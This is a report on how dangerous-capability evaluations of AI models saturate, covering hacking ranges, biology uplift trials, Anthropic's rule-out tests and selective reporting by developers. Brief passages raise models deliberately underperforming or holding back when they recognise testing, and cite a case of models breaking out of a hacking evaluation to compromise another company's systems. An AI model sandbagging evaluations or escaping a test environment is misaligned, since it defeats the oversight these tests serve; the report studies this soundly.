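A test on which leading models score near zero can start to separate them within months. This happened with ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, though it doesn't test dangerous capabilities. People can solve all of the puzzles. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.5%. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%, and in early September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

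Those scores come from the foundation's standard software, which makes them comparable. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with other software that used features OpenAI designed to help the model manage its memory. The model was the same both times, so about 37 points of the difference came from the software.

Scores on hacking tests have risen similarly. According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a model first completed one of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks in 2025. By April 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at such tasks.

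AISI built harder simulations after Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, has much stronger defences, and AISI didn't plant a route through them. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) adds that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the test, and that the Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it.

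The result doesn't mean that these models can break into any well-defended company, because AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. But GPT-5.6 Sol's zeros would have been a poor predictor of later results. AISI tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, and judged by completion rates alone, one was at the floor and two were at the ceiling.

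## Is a saturated test still evidence about danger?

A saturated test can't rank the top models, but developers also use test scores to decide whether a particular model is below a capability threshold. Researchers disagree about how much a saturated test helps with that decision.

### Ranking models and ruling out a capability

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 sorts the company's tests by the conclusion they can support. Most are "rule-out" tests, in which a score below a chosen line means that the model lacks an ability it would need to be dangerous. The rest are harder "rule-in" tests, in which a high score is a sign that the model has crossed the threshold. A model that scores above the line on a rule-out test isn't necessarily dangerous, but Anthropic can no longer use that test to argue that the model is below the threshold.

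The line is often well below the ceiling, so a test can stop working for one purpose and still work for the other:

| Leading models' scores | Can the test rank them? | Can it help rule out the ability? |
|---|---|---|
| All near zero | No | Yes, if the zeros reflect the models' limits |
| Spread out, below the line | Yes | Yes |
| Spread out, above the line | Yes | No |
| All near the ceiling | No | No |

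VCT belongs in the third row, because the leading models are past the expert average but still well short of the ceiling.

A high score on a rule-out test is still some evidence of danger. How much depends on how many harmless models would also get one. Suppose there is a 10% chance, before any testing, that a model has the dangerous ability, and that 99% of models with the ability would pass the line. Bayes' rule then gives the chance after the test:

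| Harmless models that would pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 18% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 11% | 1.1% |

A developer might start with a 10% estimate that its model is dangerous. If few harmless models pass the test, a pass more than triples that estimate. If 90% of them pass, as they might on a saturated test, the estimate hardly changes. A pass on a saturated test is therefore weak evidence of danger, but the developer has lost the reassurance that a low score would have given. It still has to rely on its starting estimate, and people disagree about what that number should be and who has to prove it.

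### Should saturation trigger precautions?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which it designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make CBRN weapons. It said it could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 was such a model, though it hadn't concluded that it was, and called the safeguards precautionary and provisional.

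Ho and Berg largely agreed with that decision. They reviewed eight developers' biological risk tests and found no strong evidence that AI models could enable amateurs to build bioweapons. But they consider only a low score on these tests a good sign that a model adds little risk, and the models were no longer getting low scores. They call a high score "highly ambiguous". Anthropic's policy at the time required the company to show that a model was below the threshold, so ambiguous results counted in favour of safeguards. Someone who thinks safeguards should wait for positive evidence of danger could accept everything Ho and Berg say about the tests and still disagree with the decision.

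The threshold can also be set wrongly. In Anthropic's trial of AI help with bioweapons planning, people with only the internet scored 25%, and the threshold for significant additional risk appeared to be a fivefold improvement. Ho and Berg point out that this would mean a score of 125%. If scores can't exceed 100%, no model could reach the threshold. The system card didn't give the range of possible scores, so readers couldn't check whether 100% was the maximum.

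Sceptics doubt that even high scores on written tests reveal much about real-world help. They argue that people learn hands-on skills, such as keeping cells alive, by doing, and that making a weapon takes equipment and materials that a chatbot can't supply. Ho and Berg think both arguments have some force, but reply that expert virologists don't seem to regard hands-on skill as much more important than the other obstacles, and that quite a lot of people already have access to laboratories.

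*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that a capability is dangerous only if it weakens a barrier between a particular kind of person and a particular harm. It cites a study in which non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. This result is about writing protocols, and the writers might still have failed in the lab. The gap between test and harm is narrower in hacking, which takes place entirely on computers. CSIS gives the example of July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a hacking evaluation and compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

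### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the sceptics' claim directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their non-profit, Active Site, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI tools. The other could use both the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

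For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether they completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

The trial also had a floor effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because both groups finished so rarely, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI making people much less successful or more than twice as successful.

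Intermediate results were more favourable to AI, as they were in AISI's network attack:

- The AI group was ahead on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.
- In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059), and the AI group got there about six days sooner.
- Combining all the tasks, in an analysis added after the main result, gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

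The trial is therefore good evidence against a large effect from mid-2025 models on novices like these. It can't distinguish no effect from a modest one. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate, partly because later models and better tools could help more.

The effect was much larger on computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI models raised novices' accuracy on a set of biology benchmarks from about 5% to over 17%. The exception was a long virology exercise, on which people with and without AI scored about the same (0.53 and 0.58). Even on written questions, novices may not make full use of a model. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, novices with AI help scored 28% on VCT, well below what the best models score on their own.

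#### Why didn't the models help more?

People in the AI group sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, but both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Within the AI group, heavier users were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told reporters that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

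Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined how much those wrong answers mattered in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND. In the DNA assembly task, participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original paper counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but only 12 of them finished the task, which looks like a failure of hands-on skill.

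Laboratory notebooks suggested otherwise. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces, some of them wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Among them, up to 41% (12 of 29) succeeded at the hands-on part, compared with 21% (12 of 56) on the original count. The people who chose correctly may also have been better in the lab, so 41% is probably too high an estimate for the whole group.

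Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. If so, the trial's result partly reflects the weaknesses of the models it used, and a trial with newer ones could find a larger effect. But trials take a long time. This one ended in August 2025, and by the time the paper came out in February 2026, Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

### How Anthropic ruled out a threshold for Opus 4.6

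Anthropic faced the problem in practice in February 2026, over AI research. One of its capability thresholds, AI R&D-4, is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. It had built sets of programming and research tasks to show that models were below this level. The table shows how Opus 4.6 did on four of them:

| Task | Line | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
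| Speeding up low-level code | 100 times faster | 190 times (427 with experimental software) |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times |
| Scaled-down versions of Anthropic's research projects | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language (complex tests) | 90% | 65.8% |

Anthropic said most of these tests were saturated and no longer provided useful evidence for ruling out AI R&D-4. By "saturated" it meant that Opus 4.6 had passed the threshold, as it had with VCT. The first two tests measure speed-up, which has no obvious ceiling, so they could presumably still rank models.

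The company instead relied mainly on the impressions of people who used the model, including those of 16 technical staff it surveyed. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher after up to three months of improvements to its tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely and two said it was already possible.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had disagreed with the majority. Several had given inconsistent answers, for example that the model could replace a researcher but probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to the card, all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic reported the result as 0 of 16.

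There are several reasons to be wary of that figure. Anthropic set no pass mark in advance, and the card mentions no similar follow-up with the eleven who had given the reassuring answer. The sample was also so small that, even if we accept the zero and treat the 16 as a random sample, up to about 17% of the technical staff could have disagreed. For the original answers, 5 out of 16, the 95% interval runs from 11% to 59%. Outsiders may also hesitate to trust a developer's survey of its own employees, and this one supported a decision in which the developer had a commercial interest.

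Anthropic said it was moving away from fixed tasks because the threshold requires the ability to manage long, ambiguous work, which its short tasks don't test, and because it thought that measuring real effects on its research could be more accurate. Staff reported that Opus 4.6 struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new and to keep track of large codebases. A separate review of internal use found a significant number of real research tasks that the model failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward.

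Anthropic also limited the consequences of wrongly concluding that Opus 4.6 was below the AI R&D-4 threshold. The threshold requires a level of security that Anthropic already had in place and a written case that it has dealt with the risks from models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic published a report on those risks anyway, a few days after the release. The card describes its conclusion as "more tenuous than for any previous model".

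In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the AI commentator thezvi thought Anthropic had been right to release the model under ASL-3, but that its process "is breaking down" and wasn't on track to get the right answer reliably for Opus 5. He complained that AISI had just three working days with an early version of the model, enough only for limited automated tests. He also worried that models might deliberately underperform, which would undermine any rule-out because it depends on low scores being genuine. Anthropic checked a random sample of 1,000 test transcripts and found no explicit underperformance, but conceded that a subtle form could go undetected.

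#### Biology

Most of the automated biology tests were saturated too, this time for CBRN-4, a threshold concerning substantial help to weapons programmes run by states with moderate resources. Anthropic relied instead on trials with experts. In one, people with PhD-level expertise wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted critical failures out of 18. In earlier rounds, an average below 4.5 failures would have been an important warning sign. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic consulted experts and lowered the cutoff to 1.8, because it thought this better reflected the obstacles to carrying out a protocol in a real lab.

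The change didn't affect the outcome, since people using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures. But people using a later model could average half as many, and the result would still count as safe under the new threshold, though not under the old one. The trial was also a poor way to rank models. People using Opus 4.5 averaged slightly fewer failures, 5.6, but they had four days for the task, while the Opus 4.6 group had three.

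### What changed in February 2026

Less than three weeks after the Opus 4.6 card came out, Anthropic replaced the policy behind it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that the first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. That version also committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Ruling out a capability level could therefore decide whether Anthropic's own rules allowed it to continue.

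The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives AI Safety Levels a smaller role. It has main sections on a safety roadmap and regular Risk Reports, with provisions for external review, and puts its notes on the levels in an appendix. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. AiNews' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports, External Review* reported that one of Anthropic's reasons was growing uncertainty, over two years under the old policy, about when models cross dangerous thresholds.

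This fits the Opus 4.6 case, where the tests couldn't support a yes-or-no answer. In a Risk Report, Anthropic can say that a capability is uncertain and describe its response, but outsiders then have less to hold the company to. Under the old policy, Anthropic came under pressure to add safeguards or find other evidence when a model passed every rule-out test. Under the new one, the people writing and reviewing the report judge how much weight to give a saturated test among many other considerations.

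### METR's time horizon

METR's measure of AI progress seems as if it should avoid the problem, because it is expressed in hours and has no maximum score. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

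To find that point, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. By early 2026, the best models could reliably do all but about a dozen of the tasks in METR's suite. Opus 4.6 solved over 80% of the suite. Its estimated time horizon was 12 hours, with a 95% interval that extended up to 60 hours.

A simplified version of the calculation shows why the upper end moves so far. Suppose that a model's odds of success halve whenever a task takes twice as long, and that we estimate its horizon from 12 tasks that each take a person eight hours:

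| Tasks solved | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 12 | 8 hours | 2 to 30 hours |
| 9 of 12 | 24 hours | 6 to 140 hours |
| 11 of 12 | 88 hours | 13 to 3,800 hours |
| 12 of 12 | none | 22 hours or more |

Successes raise the lower end of the interval around the estimate, and only failures limit the upper end. As the model fails fewer tasks, the upper end grows much faster than the estimate, and a perfect score leaves no upper end. METR has since estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon as "at least 16 hours" and says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

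Ruling out a capability depends on the upper end of the interval. Anthropic's staff thought Opus 4.6 couldn't yet manage week-long tasks on its own. A working week is about 40 hours, and METR's interval extended well past that, so its measurement couldn't show whether they were right. METR's tasks are also tidier than most research, so a long time horizon is weaker evidence that a model could do a researcher's job.

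A METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity in early 2026, forecast that if AI progress continued at the same rate, by mid-2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in the leading models. AISI's experience with hacking tests is consistent with that forecast, since two models solved its hardest simulation the first time AISI used it. But the forecast doesn't cover laboratory trials like Active Site's, in which novices were still close to the floor in 2025.

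New benchmarks would help for a while, although harder tasks cost more to make. The researcher also suggested trials with people, expert surveys and outside auditors with access to company information, each with its own problems. All of these methods, the researcher pointed out, assume that AI systems aren't yet dangerous enough to worry about. If they become that dangerous, an accurate test won't give a reassuring result.

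## Do developers favour tests at the ceiling or the floor when they report?

The public evidence doesn't show that developers favour tests at the ceiling or the floor, but it is too limited to rule this out. Outsiders can't see the tests a developer ran but didn't publish. They can still work out what a developer would gain from an uninformative test, predict the pattern of reporting that would result, and compare it with what developers have published.

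### What a developer could gain

If a new model and its predecessor both score near a test's ceiling, the developer can say that the new one is no more dangerous, but the scores could be just as close if it were more dangerous.

In its September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic judged that the model lacks CB-2 capabilities, its term for those relating to novel chemical or biological weapons. One reason was that the model's results "differed only modestly" from those of Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had already placed below that level. This similarity would mean little if most of the tests were at their ceilings. But Anthropic also says Opus 5.5 still has several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. A test at its ceiling can't reveal weaknesses, so the evidence for them must come from tests with headroom.

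A test at the floor supports the claim that a model is below a capability threshold. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI put the models below Critical for hacking, the top level of its risk framework. It explained that GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, but couldn't carry out complete attacks on hardened targets without human help.

Choosing which tests to report makes either claim easier to support. Suppose a new model is more capable, and a developer runs five independent tests that each have a 60% chance of showing the improvement. The chance that at least one shows no improvement is 92% (1 − 0.6⁵). A developer that reported only reassuring results would nearly always have one to report, and every number it published would be accurate.

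#### The pull of marketing

Developers also want to show that their models are the best, which encourages them to report tests where those models visibly lead. This includes hacking tests, because security teams pay for models that are good at hacking. OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertised that the model "saturates" ExploitBench with a score of 100%. In November, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version for approved security customers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for the previous cyber model.

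Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is a ceiling result, but it still showed a lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored about 70%. Once a second model also reaches 100%, the test can no longer show which of the two is more capable.

Investors are another audience. According to Anthropic's *Announcements* page, the company launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and began the roadshow for its stock market listing the next day. The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 ahead of potential IPO* says Fable 5.2 beat several rivals on most of the evaluations Anthropic published. On FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, it scored 49.1%, compared with 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

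Results like these could come from a better model or from a selective choice of tests. If a developer compares its model with an equally good one on ten tests, and the measured gap on each test has a standard error of three points, its model's largest lead will average about 4.6 points.

Marketing can give a developer that is behind a reason to favour saturated tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) compares Indian models with leading ones using published scores. Sarvam AI's Sarvam-105B scored 90.6% on MMLU and 98.6% on MATH-500, two general benchmarks that the best models have nearly maxed out. On Humanity's Last Exam, where models still have room to improve, it scored 11.2% and Claude Opus 5 scored 64.7%. A reader who saw only the first two scores might think the Indian model was close to the frontier. Agarwal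 and Jain don't accuse anyone of trying to create that impression.

### The innocent explanations

There are also ordinary reasons to report a test that no longer separates models:

- **Continuity.** Readers can follow progress only if a developer keeps using the same tests.
- **Cost.** Automatically graded questions are cheap, while a trial with human participants can take months.
- **Secrecy.** Publishing details of a harder test might help someone who wants to cause harm, or let the answers leak into training data.
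- **No better test.** A harder one may not exist yet.

Each explanation predicts a somewhat different pattern:

| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Reassurance from the ceiling | Saturated tests stay in reports after harder ones are available, and results that show a jump are missing |
| Reassurance from the floor | All-or-nothing scoring, few attempts and no partial credit, with tests disappearing once models start to succeed |
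| Marketing | Large leads feature prominently, especially in fields where the developer sells a product, and tests that a rival wins are missing |
| Continuity | Old tests stay alongside new ones, with unchanged scoring, whatever the results |
| Cost | Question sets dominate, and trials with people are rare at every developer |
| Secrecy | Questions stay private, but harmless details such as sample sizes and score ranges are public |
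| No better test | All developers use the same old tests, and drop them soon after a harder one appears |

Some of these patterns are hard to tell apart. Dropping a saturated test for a harder one fits both "no better test" and marketing, because a stronger model can also show its lead on the harder test. Keeping the saturated test fits continuity, cost and reassurance. Evidence about results missing from the reports would help most in telling the patterns apart, but outsiders don't have it.

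### The biology tests of 2025

In their June 2025 review, Ho and Berg calculated that automatically graded benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Two of the three most common benchmarks, WMDP and LAB-Bench, were already largely saturated.

The percentages come from small numbers of evaluations. Ho and Berg counted ten biology evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. If the percentages refer to those reports, four of Anthropic's ten evaluations were benchmarks, as were two of OpenAI's four. Replacing one of OpenAI's other evaluations with a benchmark would have raised its share to 75%.

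The shares also describe the tests' format, not how much headroom they had. VCT counts as a benchmark, but scores on it were far from the ceiling in 2025. Anthropic's bioweapons planning trial doesn't count as one, and its threshold for concern may have been impossible to reach.

These figures fit the cost explanation best. Benchmarks are the cheapest evaluations to run, and Google DeepMind, which had the highest share, did less extensive biology testing than Anthropic or OpenAI. The figures fit the reassurance explanation less well, since high scores on these benchmarks were one of Anthropic's reasons for adding safeguards.

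Ho and Berg think secrecy explains part of what developers left out, but probably not all of it. Reports often omitted details that seem unlikely to help a terrorist, such as a score range or who the testers were. If secrecy were the only reason, developers would have published those details (see the table above), so there was another reason too, perhaps only haste.

Ho and Berg found no information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested for biological risk. They also noted that OpenAI's biology section for o3 and o4-mini was much shorter than its sections for o1 and o3-mini. A developer can avoid an awkward result more simply by publishing less, or nothing, than by finding a test at its ceiling.

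Some of these gaps have since narrowed. According to *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026), xAI's Grok 4.6 was the first Grok model with extensive documentation. OpenAI's November 2026 card covers biological capabilities on pages 7 to 22, according to *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026).

### Do developers report saturated benchmarks more often?

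Of the researchers discussed here, only Akhtar and colleagues, who built the saturation index, tested statistically whether benchmarks that appear in more developers' reports are more saturated. After controlling for the benchmarks' age, they found no association (ρ = 0.05, p = 0.73). The correlation coefficient ρ runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no correlation.

The result offers limited reassurance, partly because the sample is small. With 60 benchmarks, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.2 to 0.3. A study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true value is about 0.35 or higher, so it could easily miss a modest tendency to favour saturated tests.

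The way Akhtar and colleagues chose their benchmarks further weakens their study as evidence about hazard tests. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that the main developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and kept those that appeared in at least five reports. They added others from highly cited papers and from searches to fill gaps. A test that a developer used once and then dropped would rarely have made it into the sample, even though that is one of the patterns we would want to examine.

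They also required public documentation, text-only questions and an up-to-date leaderboard. These rules suit a study of general benchmarks but exclude many hazard tests. Most questions in VCT include an image, and Anthropic's Firefox test and AISI's simulated networks aren't public benchmarks with open leaderboards.

Developers also have little reason to want scores to tie on general benchmarks, because no developer's safety framework requires added safeguards when a model does well on a maths test. A tie on a hazard test, by contrast, can help to justify a release.

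The analysis compares how often developers reported a benchmark with how saturated it is on recent leaderboards. A test that had plenty of headroom when five developers reported it in 2023, but reached its ceiling in 2025, counts as both widely reported and saturated. Some developers might also drop saturated tests while others keep them, and these habits could cancel out, leaving the overall correlation near zero.

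Neither this study nor Ho and Berg's measured how much headroom a test had when a developer chose to report it. We need that figure and can calculate it from old reports, because each score has a date.

### Tests that developers have replaced

Developers' own changes to their testing are some of the best evidence that they don't prefer uninformative tests. The clearest case is Anthropic, which called Cybench saturated in February 2026, although a ceiling effect would have helped it claim that each new model was no more dangerous than the last. In April, it published the Firefox results, in which Mythos Preview did far better than any earlier model.

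By September, the hacking tests named in Anthropic's summary for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147. The company reported that Mythos 5.1 "substantially outperforms" Opus 5 on almost all the hacking tests in the card. A developer that wanted tied scores to reassure readers would have chosen other tests or left these results out.

But the change also suited Anthropic commercially, because it was offering its most capable hacking models to selected organisations and the harder tests showed their value. The new tests are only partly useful for comparing developers, because OpenAI also reports scores on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, but OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147 are Anthropic's own tests.

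Anthropic seems more likely to have kept reporting VCT for continuity. It was still reporting scores in July 2026, more than a year after it had declared the test saturated. Those scores included Opus 5's lead over Mythos 5, which was not reassuring.

#### OpenAI and ExploitBench

OpenAI replaced ExploitBench as soon as Astra reached 100% on it. OpenAI said the old test might be contaminated, because the model could have seen the vulnerabilities, or discussions of them, during training. The new internal version uses 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities that became public more recently.

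Astra scored 39.0% on this version and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch. If we treat the 20 vulnerabilities as independent, the gap of 27.5 points is about 2.1 standard errors, just enough to be statistically significant. Repeat runs and a question-by-question comparison could make the difference more or less certain.

The fall from 100% to 39% doesn't show how much contamination there was. ExploitBench gives partial credit, whereas OpenAI describes its internal results in terms of running arbitrary code, the hardest part of an exploit. The newer vulnerabilities could also be harder to exploit.

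Replacing the test left room for higher scores again but made comparison with other companies harder, since Anthropic can't run OpenAI's internal version. Campsie and colleagues, who reviewed 22 model and system cards, observed more generally that harder tests interrupt comparisons between releases, and that two releases can each have long tables with few results in common. They don't regard this as suspicious, because developers often introduce their own tests when existing ones no longer capture the risks they care about.

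#### General benchmarks and LAB-Bench

Leading developers have also stopped reporting general benchmarks whose scores are at the ceiling. Agarwal and Jain found no MMLU or MATH-500 scores for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. They link this to saturation, but warn that a developer may also leave out a benchmark because of cost, strategy or how it wants to position its model. For example, Opus 5 had the best SWE-bench Pro score in their comparison, but Anthropic didn't publish its scores on three other coding tests, so the tables for those tests don't show that it was a competitor.

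Their survey also covers some tests used to assess danger. They found no LAB-Bench score for any of the four models, but OpenAI reported 43.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the open-ended version of LAB-Bench's ProtocolQA. This suggests that developers moved from an easy format to one where scores still have room to rise. It isn't conclusive, because a developer might report another part of LAB-Bench under that part's own name.

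Only OpenAI and Anthropic had reported scores on the survey's four hacking tests. Agarwal and Jain couldn't tell whether the developers of the other two models had run the tests and withheld the results, or never run them.

### A count of recent results

The table below classifies hazard-test results by their position in the usable range, which runs from the floor to the estimated ceiling. A result counts as "ceiling" if it is at least 90% of the way up, "floor" if it is no more than 10% of the way up, and "middle" otherwise.

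The floor is zero, or close to it, for every test. The ceiling is 100%, except that Epoch AI has estimated ceilings of 95% for CyberGym and 65% for ExploitGym. The five percentage scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5's score on ExploitBench come from Agarwal and Jain. Astra's score on ExploitGym comes from Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

**This report's own count of results from June to September 2026**

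| Model | Test | Result | Position in range | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | CVE-Bench | 93% | 0.93 | Ceiling |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | CyberGym | 83.6% | 0.88 | Middle |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ExploitBench | about 70% | 0.70 | Middle |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ExploitGym, six hours | 35% | 0.54 | Middle |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ProtocolQA, open-ended | 43.5% | 0.44 | Middle |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Complete attacks on hardened targets | no successes | 0 | Floor |
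| GPT-6 Astra | ExploitBench | 100% | 1.00 | Ceiling |
| GPT-6 Astra | ExploitGym | 42.4% | 0.65 | Middle |
| GPT-6 Astra | ExploitBench, internal version | 39.0% | 0.39 | Middle |
| GPT-6 Astra | FrontierCyber, Elite level (private, run by Irregular) | 0% | 0 | Floor |
| Claude Opus 5 | ExploitBench | about 70% | 0.70 | Middle |
| Claude Opus 5 | VCT | 59% | 0.59 | Middle |
| Claude Opus 5 | First long virology exercise | 0.80 | 0.80 | Middle |
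| Claude Opus 5 | Second long virology exercise | 0.87 | 0.87 | Middle |

Of the 14 results, ten are in the middle, two at the ceiling and two at the floor. This doesn't suggest that developers mostly publish uninformative tests. But the count depends on the cut-off. If the ceiling started at 80% of the range instead of 90%, it would include five results, and half of the 14 would be at the ceiling or the floor.

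The sample has larger problems than the cut-off. It covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta, and it omits the November models GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Its list of tests is incomplete for every card. Many of the scores come from launch material, news reports and a survey that recorded the best score on each test. These sources all favour impressive results, so ties and unpublished scores of zero are probably under-represented.

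The count can therefore disprove only the most sweeping accusation, that developers publish only tests at the ceiling or the floor, and it can't reliably estimate the share of tests at each extreme.

The table is also a snapshot, and scores on these tests change quickly. OpenAI's score on ExploitBench rose from 70% of the test's range with GPT-5.6 to 100% with GPT-6 Astra. ExploitGym may be the next to reach its ceiling. GPT-6 Cyber's score of 48.5% is about 75% of the way to Epoch AI's estimated ceiling, and a score of 58.5% would count as "ceiling" in the table.

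### Biology in the GPT-6.2 card

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) divides its biology tests into one group for assessing whether a model reaches OpenAI's High level, one for Critical, and one for "additional informational assessments". OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 Astra High in biology but not Critical.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that scores fell slightly on the High tests compared with GPT-6 Astra and showed a small net gain on the Critical tests. But Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. SecureBio found some improvements and some regressions, and two leading experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats.

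OpenAI's own scores alone would have made the model look no more dangerous than its predecessor. OpenAI also included Sequitur's contrary finding in the card, which is evidence against the idea that it filters out bad news. But judging by the section numbers, the finding seems to belong to the informational group, so it may have influenced the decision less than a test in the other two groups.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) provides a second check on this card. It came out two weeks after the model, with a full technical report on every benchmark. Like OpenAI, SecureBio found mixed changes and no distinct jump in biological capability, although it had only four days between receiving access and delivering its preliminary findings.

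thezvi suspects another cause for the flat scores: the model may have recognised that it was being tested and held back. That would produce a reassuring result without any selection by the developer.

Some of the card's new tests may be too small to show moderate differences between models. Turner quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, in which a model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. Keeping the results unpublished prevents leaks, but if we treat each as one right-or-wrong question, two models that score about 50% would need to differ by around 30 points for the gap to be significant. A tie would be weak evidence that the models are equally capable, even though neither was near the ceiling or the floor. OpenAI describes Bio-Probe as exploratory, so it may not intend the test to support a firm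 conclusion.

OpenAI has also kept older tests. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for the life sciences, lists eight biological and chemical evaluations. They include the open-ended ProtocolQA and a virology troubleshooting test, along with newer tests on predicting how proteins behave. This mix is what we would expect if developers keep old tests for continuity. The addendum has a section on beneficial uses in medicine and genomics, so OpenAI had reasons to show both that the model was good at biology and that it was safe.

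### What this can prove about motive

Reporting a test at the floor isn't suspicious in itself. Even an honest argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability has to rest on low scores, so we would expect both honest and dishonest developers to report them. Readers need to know whether the model scored zero because it lacks the ability or because of the test itself.

OpenAI's claim about GPT-5.6 Sol has some outside support, because the model also failed every run on Zero Energy. Refusals are unlikely to explain those failures, since the hacking safeguards were off, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

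Zero Energy also shows that extreme scores can arise without a commercial motive. AISI doesn't sell models, and it wanted a test that would last. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168.

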